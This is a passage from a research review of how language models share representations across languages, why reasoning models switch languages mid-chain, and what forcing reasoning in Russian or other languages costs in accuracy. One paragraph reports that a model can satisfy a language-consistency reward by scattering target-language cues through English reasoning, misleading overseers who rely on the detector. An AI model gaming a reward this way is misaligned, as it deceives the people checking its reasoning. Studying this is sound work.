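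Despite the apparent contradiction, this result and Lim and colleagues' finding that languages became more separate in larger models could both be right, because the two studies measured different things. If a larger model represented a concept with the same features in English and Russian but added a strong signal for Russian, the two activations would be further apart even though they shared most of their features. But Anthropic compared only two models from one company, and settling the question would require making both measurements on the same models.

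Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap increases with the length of the text. A longer text gives stray features more chances to become active, which could have explained the increase, so they compared single sentences from English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, in which case short test prompts understate how much two languages share. Jermyn and Gurnee present the result as preliminary.

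Even a high overlap wouldn't show that a model reasons identically in two languages, because the measure leaves out where in a text a feature was active and what effect it had. For example, "The Volga is longer than the Danube" and «Дунай длиннее Волги» ("The Danube is longer than the Volga") contradict each other but would probably activate nearly the same features.

### Training with less English, or none

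Training models without English tests more directly whether the shared features depend on it. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20 to 90 per cent of the training text, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. Another model was trained without any English. They trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of text in the five languages so that its training data wouldn't favour English.

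They trained a transcoder on each model and scored how multilingual its features were. Let p_l be the share of a feature's active text samples that are in language l. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_5 log p_5) ÷ log 5.

A feature active only in German scores 0, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. A feature that divides its activity equally between French and German scores 0.43. The score does not show which languages are involved, and very different features can have similar scores. A feature with 80 per cent of its activity in English and 5 per cent in each of the other languages would score 0.48, close to the score of the French and German feature.

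In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end, whatever share of their training data was English. Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 showed the same pattern. So did the model trained without English, whose score peaked in layers 5 and 6. Only a set of 4-layer models lacked the pattern, and they may be too shallow for it.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a shared space doesn't need English at its centre. Harrasse and colleagues also call the shared space a property of the architecture. That is harder to establish, because limited capacity could lead a model to reuse features across languages whatever its design. The share of English in the training data seems to affect where the shared space lies, but not whether it exists. As that share rose, the overlap between features specific to other languages and English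 ones rose from 77 to 84 per cent.

The attribution graphs for individual sentences mostly showed the same three stages, whether the model was predicting a content word, such as the last word of "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", or a preposition, such as the "of" that should follow "It was a piece". Determiners such as "the" were the main exception, and their circuits remained largely specific to one language. Schut and colleagues had reported something similar using the logit lens, although they found that prepositions were an exception too. The lower sharing for determiners is unsurprising, since languages use them so differently.

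A few features in the last layers mainly determined the output language. Each was active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in its language. Replacing one language's features with another's made words in the new language much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments. English had fewer of these features than the other languages, which again suggests that it is the default.

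Models do worse outside English even though languages share so much inside them. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues gave a model further training in Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. The largest changes were in the last layers, where features for the training language became stronger. The researchers also found that even the balanced tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the model put back together in its first few layers. In more than 40 example circuits, the connections to the important clusters were weaker when a word was split, and strengthening the features that had changed in training could help the model find the right answer.

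These results suggest that the links into and out of the shared space are weak, as did the cases in which Llama-2 had the right answer in its middle layers and then gave a wrong one. The evidence from further training is not decisive, because a model trained on more German will get better at producing German words whether or not difficulty producing them had limited it before. The largest model in the study is also very small by current standards.

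### Evidence that includes Russian

Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Harrasse and colleagues tested Russian, but *When Meanings Meet* (2026) did. Its test takes activations from a prompt in which the model translates one concept and inserts them while the model translates another. The language pairs include Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. If the model writes the inserted concept in the new target language, it must represent concepts in a compatible way across the two prompts. The study ran this test on copies of EuroLLM, a multilingual model, saved at different points in pretraining, and found that shared concept spaces appear early.

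Most of the other evidence on Russian concerns grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features that represent number, gender, tense and other grammatical categories in 23 languages. They used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct one layer's activations from features instead of imitating the MLPs. For each language and category, they trained a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3 or Aya-23 and identified the 32 features that most influenced it. Two languages shared as many as about 21 of these 32 features, an overlap of 50 per cent when measured against all the features in either set. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

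The probes depended heavily on the shared features. When the researchers removed the most widely shared quarter of them from Llama 3's activations, average accuracy fell to 64 per cent, not far above chance. Removing all of them lowered it only a little further, to 61 per cent.

Still, a probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it. Brinkmann and colleagues found that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output. In a separate test, changing a single feature during translation often turned a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural. That test covered English, French, German and Turkish, but not Russian.

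Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested the effect on predictions in 15 languages, including Russian. Consider "The man near the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The men near the cabinet", which calls for "are". Let b be an activation from the singular sentence and s the matching one from the plural sentence. The researchers trained the method to find a single direction a, of length one, such that replacing b with

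b + (a · s − a · b) a

makes "are" more likely. This changes the activation along that direction and leaves everything else alone. They then used the same direction on sentences in other languages. They did this for verb number, for the choice between "he" and "she", and for sentences such as "I know what she saw", where the object comes before the verb.

In all four models tested, directions learned in one language worked in others far better than in control tests. The effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax, and the amount of training text seemed to matter less. In the one model whose training data was public, the correlation between the amount of text in a language and how readily its mechanisms transferred was 0.23 for verb number and 0.20 for displaced objects, but 0.72 for pronoun gender. These correlations are only suggestive because they are based on 7 to 13 languages.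 If they hold up, the amount of training text in a language may be a poor guide to how much of its grammar it shares with others.

Sharing also seems to depend on whether two languages need the same operation. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the units that control which earlier tokens a model draws information from. They gave models prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" in 29 languages, including Russian, and measured how much each head contributed to the right verb ending. Among languages that change the verb to match the subject, the heads' contributions had an average correlation of 0.59. The correlation was much lower between these languages and ones such as Swedish, where "speak" is "talar" for every subject.

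English falls in between because it changes the verb only in the third person singular ("I speak" but "he speaks"). In all six models, English resembled the conjugating languages more when the third person singular was involved than when the verb stayed the same. The heads that two conjugating languages shared also drew on the subject and the verb in similar proportions in both languages. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers kept only those that the models answered correctly, so the results may not apply to ordinary text or to cases where the models make mistakes.

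Some features for Russian grammar are not shared across all languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists a feature that responds mainly to word endings that mark case, number and gender in Russian and some other Slavic languages. The feature also responds to pieces of names, such as «Александ», so it may be less specific to grammar than this description suggests. Still, it would make sense for a model to have both shared and language-specific grammar features. For example, a shared feature could represent the plural, while a Russian or Slavic one handled the endings that express it.

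### Concepts that do not line up

Even when languages share a grammatical category, they may use it differently. The Danube is masculine in Russian («Дунай») and feminine in German ("die Donau"), so a shared feature for feminine gender would have to be active for the river in German but not in Russian. Finnish has many more cases than German. Boguraev and colleagues point out that English distinguishes only singular and plural, while Arabic also has a dual, for exactly two. A direction learned from English might change number in Arabic but miss the dual. Brinkmann and colleagues note that sharing could introduce bias if two languages attach different associations to the same category.

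Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that some concepts can't be matched across languages even in principle. Such concepts include words that manage a conversation rather than describe anything, terms that have built up layers of meaning over time, and honorifics. A mild example is the choice between «ты» and «вы» in Russian, which are both "you" in English. A model that used one representation for all three words would lose the difference in politeness unless it stored it elsewhere.

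Models can sometimes keep associations that are specific to one language. Harrasse and colleagues found Arabic features that connected "qalb", meaning heart, with its older sense of change or transformation, a connection that the English word lacks. Hsieh and Lian found that translation failures depended on a language's family and resource level, but not its script. This evidence is open to other explanations, since the effect of resource level could simply reflect a shortage of training text.

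In a case study of Yami, an Austronesian language spoken on an island off Taiwan, the activations for Yami in nine models followed a pattern that grouped it with other Austronesian and low-resource languages. But when the researchers intervened on neurons that seemed specific to a language, the results were no better than when they chose neurons at random.

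## Why models switch languages in the middle of their reasoning

Languages share so much inside a model that it can start a chain of thought in one language and continue it in another. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in 2024. Asked in Chinese to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the model reasoned mostly in Chinese but wrote that a division 会undefined ("would be undefined"). It began a later sentence with 对于 ("for") and finished it in English with "positive y-axis, θ is π/2 radians". Its answer was correct.

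Only switches within a chain of thought count as language mixing. A model that reasons entirely in English and then answers in Russian isn't mixing, though some of the measures below would count it as mixing.

### Counting switches

Suppose a model wrote this about the two rivers:

> Длина Волги 3500 км. The Danube is about 2,900, поэтому Волга длиннее.

("The Volga is 3,500 km long. The Danube is about 2,900, so the Volga is longer.") Not counting the numbers, the passage has three Russian words, then four English, then three Russian. It therefore switches language twice, and 4 of its 10 words, or 40 per cent, are outside the prompt's language. Li and colleagues calculate both figures using tokens instead of words, along with the share of problems that have at least one switch.

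Mathematical notation would inflate all three, because "sin x" and "ABC" look like English in a Chinese or Russian text. So the researchers remove formulas, digits, function names, single letters and short strings of capitals before looking for places where Chinese characters appear next to Latin letters. The same method would work for Russian and English, but not for two languages that share an alphabet.

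How common language switching appears depends on how it is measured. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in 77.4 per cent of the Chinese versions, 7.22 times per problem on average. Yet only 4.28 per cent of its tokens were not in Chinese, so most switches lasted only a word or a phrase. It switched in 0.6 per cent of the English versions. Models mostly switch into English, although at least one has answered English prompts in Russian.

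Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, cover 15 languages (not including Russian) with a different measure. They run a language detector on each line of a chain, average each language's share over a dataset, and take the entropy of the result. A higher figure is meant to indicate more mixing, but a model that wrote half its chains in French and half in English would score highly without ever switching within a chain. The detector also often can't classify a line that contains two languages, and much of QwQ-32B-Preview's mixing occurs within such lines.

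### Training that rewards only the answer

The leading explanation for mixing starts with how developers train reasoning models. To make R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek took a base model fresh from pretraining and went straight to reinforcement learning, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. For each question the model made 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward r with those of the rest of the group:

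advantage = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Russian problem. Three of the four attempts that mix in some English are correct, compared with one of the four entirely in Russian. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives correct attempts an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The mixed attempts average +0.5 and the Russian ones −0.5, so training will favour mixing. If the two kinds did equally well, both averages would be zero, and training would neither favour nor discourage mixing.

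The first switches have to come from somewhere, and DeepSeek's researchers suspect the base model's training text, which was mostly Chinese and English. Normally, later training on human-approved answers suppresses switching, because people prefer to read one language. Li and colleagues compared models from different stages on the Chinese version of MATH500:

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside Chinese |
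|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example answers, human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Example answers, human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
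| R1 | The same, plus a reward for consistent language | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

The Qwen models fit the explanation well. But developers change several things between releases, and Li and colleagues call their claim about the cause preliminary.

They also followed one small model through reinforcement learning. On English problems, the share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25 per cent at the start to 100 per cent by step 1,800. Mixed responses scored higher than monolingual ones at the first four checkpoints (0.68 against 0.44 at step 800, for example), as they should if the explanation is right. But at step 1,200 the monolingual responses scored higher, 0.61 against 0.56, and mixing still rose to 100 per cent afterwards. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests samples of about 64 responses. If so, only nine responses were monolingual at step 1,200. It is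 also odd that this model mixed languages so often on English problems, since none of the four R1 models in the main comparison did.

A cleaner test comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. They first taught a small Qwen3 base model to reason in the language of the prompt, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Their measure was

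consistency = (steps in the prompt's language) ÷ (steps in any natural language),

which leaves out steps that are pure formula. On competition mathematics in French, consistency fell from 79.2 to 3.1 per cent while accuracy rose from 25.3 to 33.7 per cent. In Thai, consistency fell from 89.6 to 0.2 per cent and accuracy rose from 22.2 to 31.5. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes the same reversion to the language that dominated pretraining, with severe damage to performance in low-resource languages.

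These models had almost stopped mixing languages by the end because they had switched entirely to another one. Mixing may therefore be an intermediate state that lasts longest in a language such as Chinese, in which the model is nearly as good as in English.

### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

DeepSeek's researchers found R1-Zero's chains hard to read, partly because they combined Chinese and English. When they trained R1, they added a third reward:

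language reward = (words in the target language) ÷ (all words in the chain of thought).

The river chain above would earn 0.6. If a correct answer is worth 1, that chain earns 1.6 in total and an all-Russian chain with the same answer earns 2, so using English now lowers the reward. The reduction is modest compared with that for a wrong answer, which would earn only 1 even in perfect Russian.

To test how the language reward affected accuracy, DeepSeek's researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. Language consistency steadily deteriorated without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made performance in coding slightly worse, a loss the researchers accepted for the sake of readability. The experiment is weak evidence that mixing languages helps models reason, though later papers often cite it for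 that claim, because it found only a slight loss on one of two benchmarks in one small model.

The reward did not eliminate mixing either. On logic puzzles, Wang, Lange and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.48 for R1 with French prompts, compared with 0.08 for Chinese and 0.02 for English. DeepSeek warns in its paper that R1 may reason and answer in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

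Surprisingly, R1 switched languages more often than R1-Zero in Li and colleagues' test, in 27.1 per cent of Chinese problems against 10.9 per cent. They suggest this may be because they had each model always pick its most probable next token, which could hide switches that appear when it samples more freely. The last column of the table suggests another explanation. R1-Zero switched less often but stayed in other languages longer, with 0.82 per cent of its tokens outside Chinese against 0.38 per cent for R1. DeepSeek's reward penalises the proportion of foreign words, not the number of switches, so R1's many brief switches are consistent with it, although both percentages are small.

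Rewards that judge a whole response at once have another weakness. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that a model can satisfy them by scattering cues in the target language through reasoning that is otherwise in English. An overseer who relied on the same language detector as the reward would wrongly believe the reasoning was in the user's language.

### What the switches are for

Li and colleagues identified four patterns of language switching in QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning. The most common was a switch for a single word or phrase, apparently for precision or brevity. For example, "undefined" takes one token, while its two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and can also mean "meaningless" in one case and "not yet defined" in the other. The model also used English for technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity" and "polynomial long division", probably because they appeared mostly in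 English in its training data.

Other switches had less to do with mathematics. The model used stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" in otherwise Chinese text, perhaps because it had learned them from English examples. When it got stuck, it sometimes switched completely to English. One chain included a question in Chinese about whether the problem contained an error, then continued in English with "perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4". The model often failed to solve such problems even after switching.

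Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, add quoting as another common function of switching. A model reasoning in English may repeat a phrase from the prompt in the original language and then translate it. If a model wrote "The user asks which is длиннее, i.e. longer", a program that counts language switches would record two, but the model would only be checking that it had understood the question.

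### A useful strategy or a by-product?

Li and colleagues conclude that models mix languages as a deliberate strategy to reason better. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they blocked all English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0017). However, as the researchers acknowledge, blocking tokens may itself reduce accuracy, because it forces a model about to write "undefined" to continue with a less probable word.

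The same restriction had the opposite effect on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, where the model did better when it could use only Chinese. Questions like these appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, so switching to English moved the model out of its stronger language. Because the model switched even when this hurt its performance, the switching looks more like a habit than a strategy.

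Li and colleagues also examined switches individually by comparing how a chain of reasoning ended with and without each one. In the Gaokao data, which included some switches the researchers had forced, 76 per cent of switches made no difference to whether the answer was right, 14 per cent helped and 10 per cent did harm. Some of these effects will be luck, since changing any word early in a long chain can change the final answer. The researchers then trained a probe on the model's activations to predict which switches would help, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five divisions of the data. The gains are promising but small, and a gain of 3.3 points on a third test, which had 30 problems, amounts to one extra correct answer.

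Where switching clearly helps, it seems to do so by letting the model reason in a language it handles better. Wang, Lange and colleagues restricted three R1 models to particular scripts. On Hindi puzzles, reasoning only in Latin script raised accuracy by 44 to 115 per cent relative to the original. Allowing Hindi's own script as well gave worse results than Latin alone, which is evidence against the mixture itself being valuable. The restriction made little difference for French and English, whose script the models already favoured. It would be informative to test Russian too, because it is a well-resourced language whose script is neither Latin nor Chinese.

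Models can also learn to mix languages by imitation. DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning existing ones on 800,000 examples. It used no further reinforcement learning, so this training did not reward the models for anything that mixing achieved. On the logic puzzles, the largest of these models had an average entropy of 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the Llama model it was made from. For Arabic prompts, the figures were 0.51 and 0.08.

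Wang, Lange and colleagues found more language mixing on harder problems, and Li and colleagues found more in longer reasoning chains. Both results could mean that models switch languages as a strategy for difficult problems, or that they drift from the prompt's language as the text gets longer. Wang, Lange and colleagues attribute mixing to the model's internal preferences, because the shares of each script in the logit lens and in the chains rose and fell together across seven levels of difficulty. Some agreement is inevitable, though, because the model's last layers produce the words of the chain.

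Lin and Jurgens provide the broadest data. They first analysed about 7,000 responses to prompts in 22 languages, including Russian, from models such as R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to reasoning that was mostly in Chinese, while most other languages led to English. They measured the density of switching, which is the number of switches divided by the number of places where one could occur (2 ÷ 9, or 0.22, in the river chain). They also measured its burstiness:

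burstiness = (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ),

where μ is the average length of the stretches in one language and σ is their standard deviation. The river chain has stretches of 3, 4 and 3 words, which gives −0.75, or very regular switching. Four single words followed by a stretch of 40 would give +0.28.

After allowing for differences between models, languages and questions, the researchers found no significant relationship between the density of language switching and correct answers. Switching in bursts and using the wrong words after a switch were both associated with worse results. How smoothly the languages fitted together made no significant difference.

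A second analysis, of 80,532 responses from three smaller models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, found a different pattern. It covered seven languages, not including Russian. Dense switching was associated with wrong answers, and burstiness was slightly associated with correct ones. Lin and Jurgens attribute the discrepancy to differences in models, languages and test questions. It suggests that neither density nor burstiness is a reliable general indicator of whether mixing helps. The main language of the reasoning was much more strongly associated with correctness. Responses that reasoned mostly in English had nearly twice the odds of being correct as those that reasoned mostly in the prompt's language, which is equivalent to a chance of about 66 per cent rather than 50.

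They also tried to teach the models to switch languages better. Fine-tuning on examples of mixed-language reasoning barely changed how the models switched. Fine-tuning on translation into English, with no reasoning, made their switched words more accurate and raised accuracy in the four lowest-resource languages by 2.3 points. We would expect this result if the models switch mainly to translate.

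Language mixing seems to be a by-product of training that is sometimes useful. When training rewards only correct answers, a model can switch to its strongest language where that helps, but it has no incentive to stop switching where it doesn't. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the rate of mixing can change quickly between releases. It fell from 77.4 to 29.2 per cent between the preview and final versions of QwQ-32B, possibly because Alibaba had added a constraint on language.

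### What mixing does to a reader

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores chains of thought separately for legibility and for coverage, which is whether they contain all the reasoning needed for the answer. Its instructions lower the legibility score when some of the reasoning is not in the language of the prompt, but a chain that scores zero for legibility can still have perfect coverage. Separate scores are a sensible way to treat language mixing, because a mixed-language chain can still contain every step for someone who can read it.

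The scoring assumes that the person checking the chain also wrote the prompt. But an overseer at an AI company may be an English speaker checking conversations in Russian. A chain that drifts from Russian into English gets a lower score, but it is easier for that overseer to follow.

How much a reader loses also depends on where the switches occur. In one of QwQ-32B-Preview's English chains, about an invented currency, the only Chinese was in a line near the end: 一致的结果是6 Trinkets ("the consistent result is 6 Trinkets"). A reader who knows no Chinese could guess its meaning from the calculation above it. A complete switch at the point where the model gets stuck is more serious, because a reader who knows only the first language cannot read the passage about what might be wrong with the model's work, which may be the part an overseer most needs to see.

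Fluent language mixing can mislead even a reader who knows both languages, because a smooth switch may not preserve the meaning. In Lin and Jurgens' data, reasoning in response to Burmese prompts scored high for fluency but lower for using the right words.

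## What it costs to make a model reason in the reader's language

A Russian auditor who can't follow an English chain of thought could ask the model to reason in Russian. This would barely affect accuracy on the question about the Volga and the Danube. On harder problems it usually leads to fewer correct answers, and some models don't reliably reason in the language requested.

### Setting the thinking language

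The simplest method is to instruct the model. Qi and colleagues told models "Please always think in English", or the equivalent in another language. Any user can do this, but models often don't comply.

A stronger method is to write the first words of the chain of thought for the model, as Tam and colleagues did with «Хорошо». The model continues whatever text it has, so a chain that opens in Russian will probably stay in Russian. Qi and colleagues' phrase would be something like «По запросу я начну думать по-русски» ("By request, I will start thinking in Russian"). Barua and colleagues used a more natural opening, such as the French for "Okay, I will try to find a solution". People running an open model can insert text into the chain this way, but ordinary chatbot users generally can't.

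Developers can also fine-tune a model on chains of thought in the target language, produced either by translating English ones or by having a stronger model reason in that language. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward serves the same purpose, as does blocking tokens from other languages.

### More readable chains, fewer correct answers

To measure the cost, Qi and colleagues built XReasoning, a benchmark of 370 questions in 11 languages, including Russian. It combines AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils, with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MGSM, a set of primary-school word problems. The researchers tested six open models, pairing every question language with every thinking language. These are the averages for the two largest models, where "match" is the share of chains in the requested language:

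| Model and test | Match, instruction only | Match, with opening phrase | Correct, instruction only | Correct, with opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 32B, AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B, GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B, MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
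| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

The opening phrase lowered accuracy on the word problems only slightly or not at all. On AIME, it reduced the number of correct answers by about a third for the two large models and by roughly half for the smaller ones.

The unusually high compliance in Russian noted earlier holds whatever language the question is in. On AIME, R1-Distill 32B followed instructions to reason in Russian 96 per cent of the time and in French 4 per cent of the time, and the full-size R1 had the same problem with French. A Russian user of the 32B model would hardly need the opening phrase, so the losses in the table don't show how much accuracy the model loses by reasoning in Russian. It probably loses some, because English reasoning consistently gave higher accuracy, even for questions in other languages.

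The table also understates the loss for chains that changed language. With only an instruction, over half of the AIME chains from R1-Distill 32B were in the wrong language, usually English, so the 25.5 per cent accuracy largely reflects reasoning in English. Adding the phrase moved another 51.6 per cent of chains into the requested language and lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. If the whole loss came from those chains, their accuracy fell by about 16 points on average.

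Some of this may be due to the token limit rather than to reasoning. Qi and colleagues limited each response to 16,392 tokens. In tests by Barua and colleagues, the same model used 12,100 tokens on average for AIME problems in English. At the ratio of 1.74 that Câmara measured for Russian with the Qwen 2.5 tokenizer, an equivalent Russian response would take about 21,000 tokens and be cut off before reaching an answer. However, models don't always write equivalent amounts in different languages, and this one averaged only 7,700 tokens in French.

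### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

Barua and colleagues gave models problems in nine languages and had them reason either in English or in the language of the problem, which separates the difficulty of reading a language from the difficulty of reasoning in it. They allowed up to 32,768 tokens, so truncation is less likely to have affected the results.

Making R1-Distill 32B reason in the language of the problem instead of English lowered its accuracy on AIME by 28.8 points on average. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if at least 90 per cent of the response was in the right language. In every language, at least 95 per cent of the model's responses met that requirement, so it can't explain much of the drop.

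Making the model larger improved its ability to read other languages much more than its ability to reason in them. When larger models reasoned in English, they scored nearly as well on questions in all the high- and mid-resource languages as on questions in English. When the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned in the language of the question, it scored no higher in any of the nine languages than the 7-billion-parameter model did in English. In Marathi, Telugu and Swahili, models of every size scored near zero when reasoning in the language of the question.

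A 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama did better in those three languages, but overall it still averaged 52.6 per cent when reasoning in English and 24.2 per cent when reasoning in the native language. The scores were 58.7 and 41.7 per cent in French, and 58.0 and 39.7 per cent in Chinese. If Russian is like these two high-resource languages, reasoning in Russian would lower this model's score by 17 or 18 points. That is only a guess, and current models are far stronger than any of these.

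The cost may be much smaller on easier tasks. On MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, native reasoning was competitive with English in high- and mid-resource languages, and R1-Distill 32B did better natively in Chinese and French. Its English chains were about a quarter as long as on AIME. Barua and colleagues think this shorter length explains the smaller cost, because models struggle to sustain a long argument outside English. The tests also differ in subject matter, so length may not be the whole explanation, but the XReasoning results for easy word problems are consistent with it. For an auditor reviewing everyday requests, native reasoning would probably reduce the model's accuracy less than these competition results suggest.

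The kinds of mistakes a model makes change with the language it reasons in. Barua and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the 70-billion-parameter model's errors, and native speakers checked a sample. Faulty logical steps made up 47.6 per cent of errors in English reasoning and 34.4 per cent in native-language reasoning. Failures to produce a proper answer, such as endless repetition, rose from 0.7 per cent of errors in English to 11.3 per cent in the native language. A reader can easily spot endless repetition but learns little from it about how the model approached the problem.

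Reasoning in the native language also uses more tokens. On AIME, R1-Distill 32B averaged 19,300 tokens per response with native reasoning and 11,300 with English reasoning on the same problems. Native reasoning in Telugu averaged 31,100, close to the token limit. When Barua and colleagues measured length in bytes instead of tokens, the link between long responses and low accuracy was much weaker, so they attribute most of the difference in efficiency to scripts and tokenizers rather than to overthinking.

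### What training can repair

Pretraining affects how well a model reasons in languages other than English. Barua and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version further pretrained on a trillion tokens of mostly mathematical text in English and Chinese, after fine-tuning both on the same English reasoning chains. The extra pretraining raised the average MATH-500 score with English reasoning by one point, but the score with French reasoning fell from 67.2 to 21.2 per cent. With Chinese reasoning it fell from 76.2 to 39.8 per cent, even though the extra text included Chinese. Part of the fall came from chains that began in the right language and switched to English after a few sentences.

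Broad multilingual pretraining seems to reduce the accuracy a model loses when it reasons in the reader's language. When reasoning in languages other than English, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 36 per cent of its English score on MATH-500. Qwen3-8B, whose pretraining covered 119 languages instead of 29, averaged 66 per cent. It was also trained on twice as much text, so language coverage may not explain the whole difference.

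Because worked solutions for fine-tuning are scarce outside English, Barua and colleagues tried two substitutes. They translated 1,000 of R1's English reasoning chains into each language, and they had R1 reason about the same problems directly in each language, retrying until the result passed a language check. The second approach is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Qwen3-8B averaged 78.3 per cent on MATH-500 across the nine languages when fine-tuned on translated chains, and 72.8 per cent when fine-tuned on distilled chains. Chinese benefited most from translation, while Marathi did better with distillation.

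The researchers didn't test why translation worked better. The most likely reason is that a translated chain keeps the quality of R1's English reasoning, while a distilled one contains the mistakes R1 makes when reasoning in a language such as Thai, which the language check wouldn't remove. If this is right, the advantage should shrink as the models that supply the chains get better at reasoning in languages other than English. The advantage was small when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different base model, Olmo 3 (9.3 against 8.9 per cent on AIME).

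A modest amount of native data was enough. Training on the 1,000 translated chains gave a higher average on MATH-500 than training on 20,000 English ones (78.3 against 62.6 per cent), although the French score was slightly higher with the English data. Training on only 1,000 English chains gave an average of 33.4 per cent.

Qi and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from fine-tuning. They trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill on 100 translated reasoning chains in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. After the Thai training, the share of AIME chains in Thai rose from 29.1 to 99.6 per cent, but accuracy fell from 18.6 to 4.6 per cent. They also tested Russian questions, though they didn't train a model to reason in Russian. On those questions, the share of chains in Thai rose from 25 to 100 per cent and accuracy fell from 23.9 to 5.5 per cent. Training on 250 chains instead of 100 recovered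 only a little of the lost accuracy. After the Telugu training, accuracy on GPQA was 3 per cent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so most responses probably never reached a usable answer.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Qi and colleagues started with a finished reasoning model that mostly ignored the instruction and reasoned in another language, so their baseline score benefits from English. Barua and colleagues started with a base model, compared different training data, and required native-language reasoning throughout. By their measure, fine-tuning helps a great deal, but a gap remains. On AIME, the models trained on translated chains averaged 20.8 per cent, while one trained on the English originals scored 33.0 per cent in English. Training on a hundred examples can apparently get a model to use the required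 language, but not to reason well in it.

### A model built to reason in Russian

The Gen-T Team's *T-pro 2.0* had far more native data than any of these, including the roughly 27,000 Russian reasoning examples mentioned earlier. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 500,000 instructions, then trained it on about 100,000 examples showing which answers people prefer. It scored 64.6 per cent on a Russian version of AIME and 79.9 per cent on T-Math, the developers' own benchmark of olympiad problems. It also beat Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size, on several general Russian benchmarks.

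These scores suggest that a model can reason well in Russian when its developers make that a priority. They don't measure what the model loses by reasoning in Russian, which would require the same model to solve the same problems in English. That comparison would be easy because T-Math, the instruction data and the weights of *T-pro 2.0* are all public. The model can also answer without writing out its reasoning, and a public demonstration shows both modes. The developers sped up the model with speculative decoding, in which a small helper model drafts several tokens at a time for the main model to check. This offsets some of the delay caused by longer Russian chains of reasoning.

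### Different thinking languages, different answers

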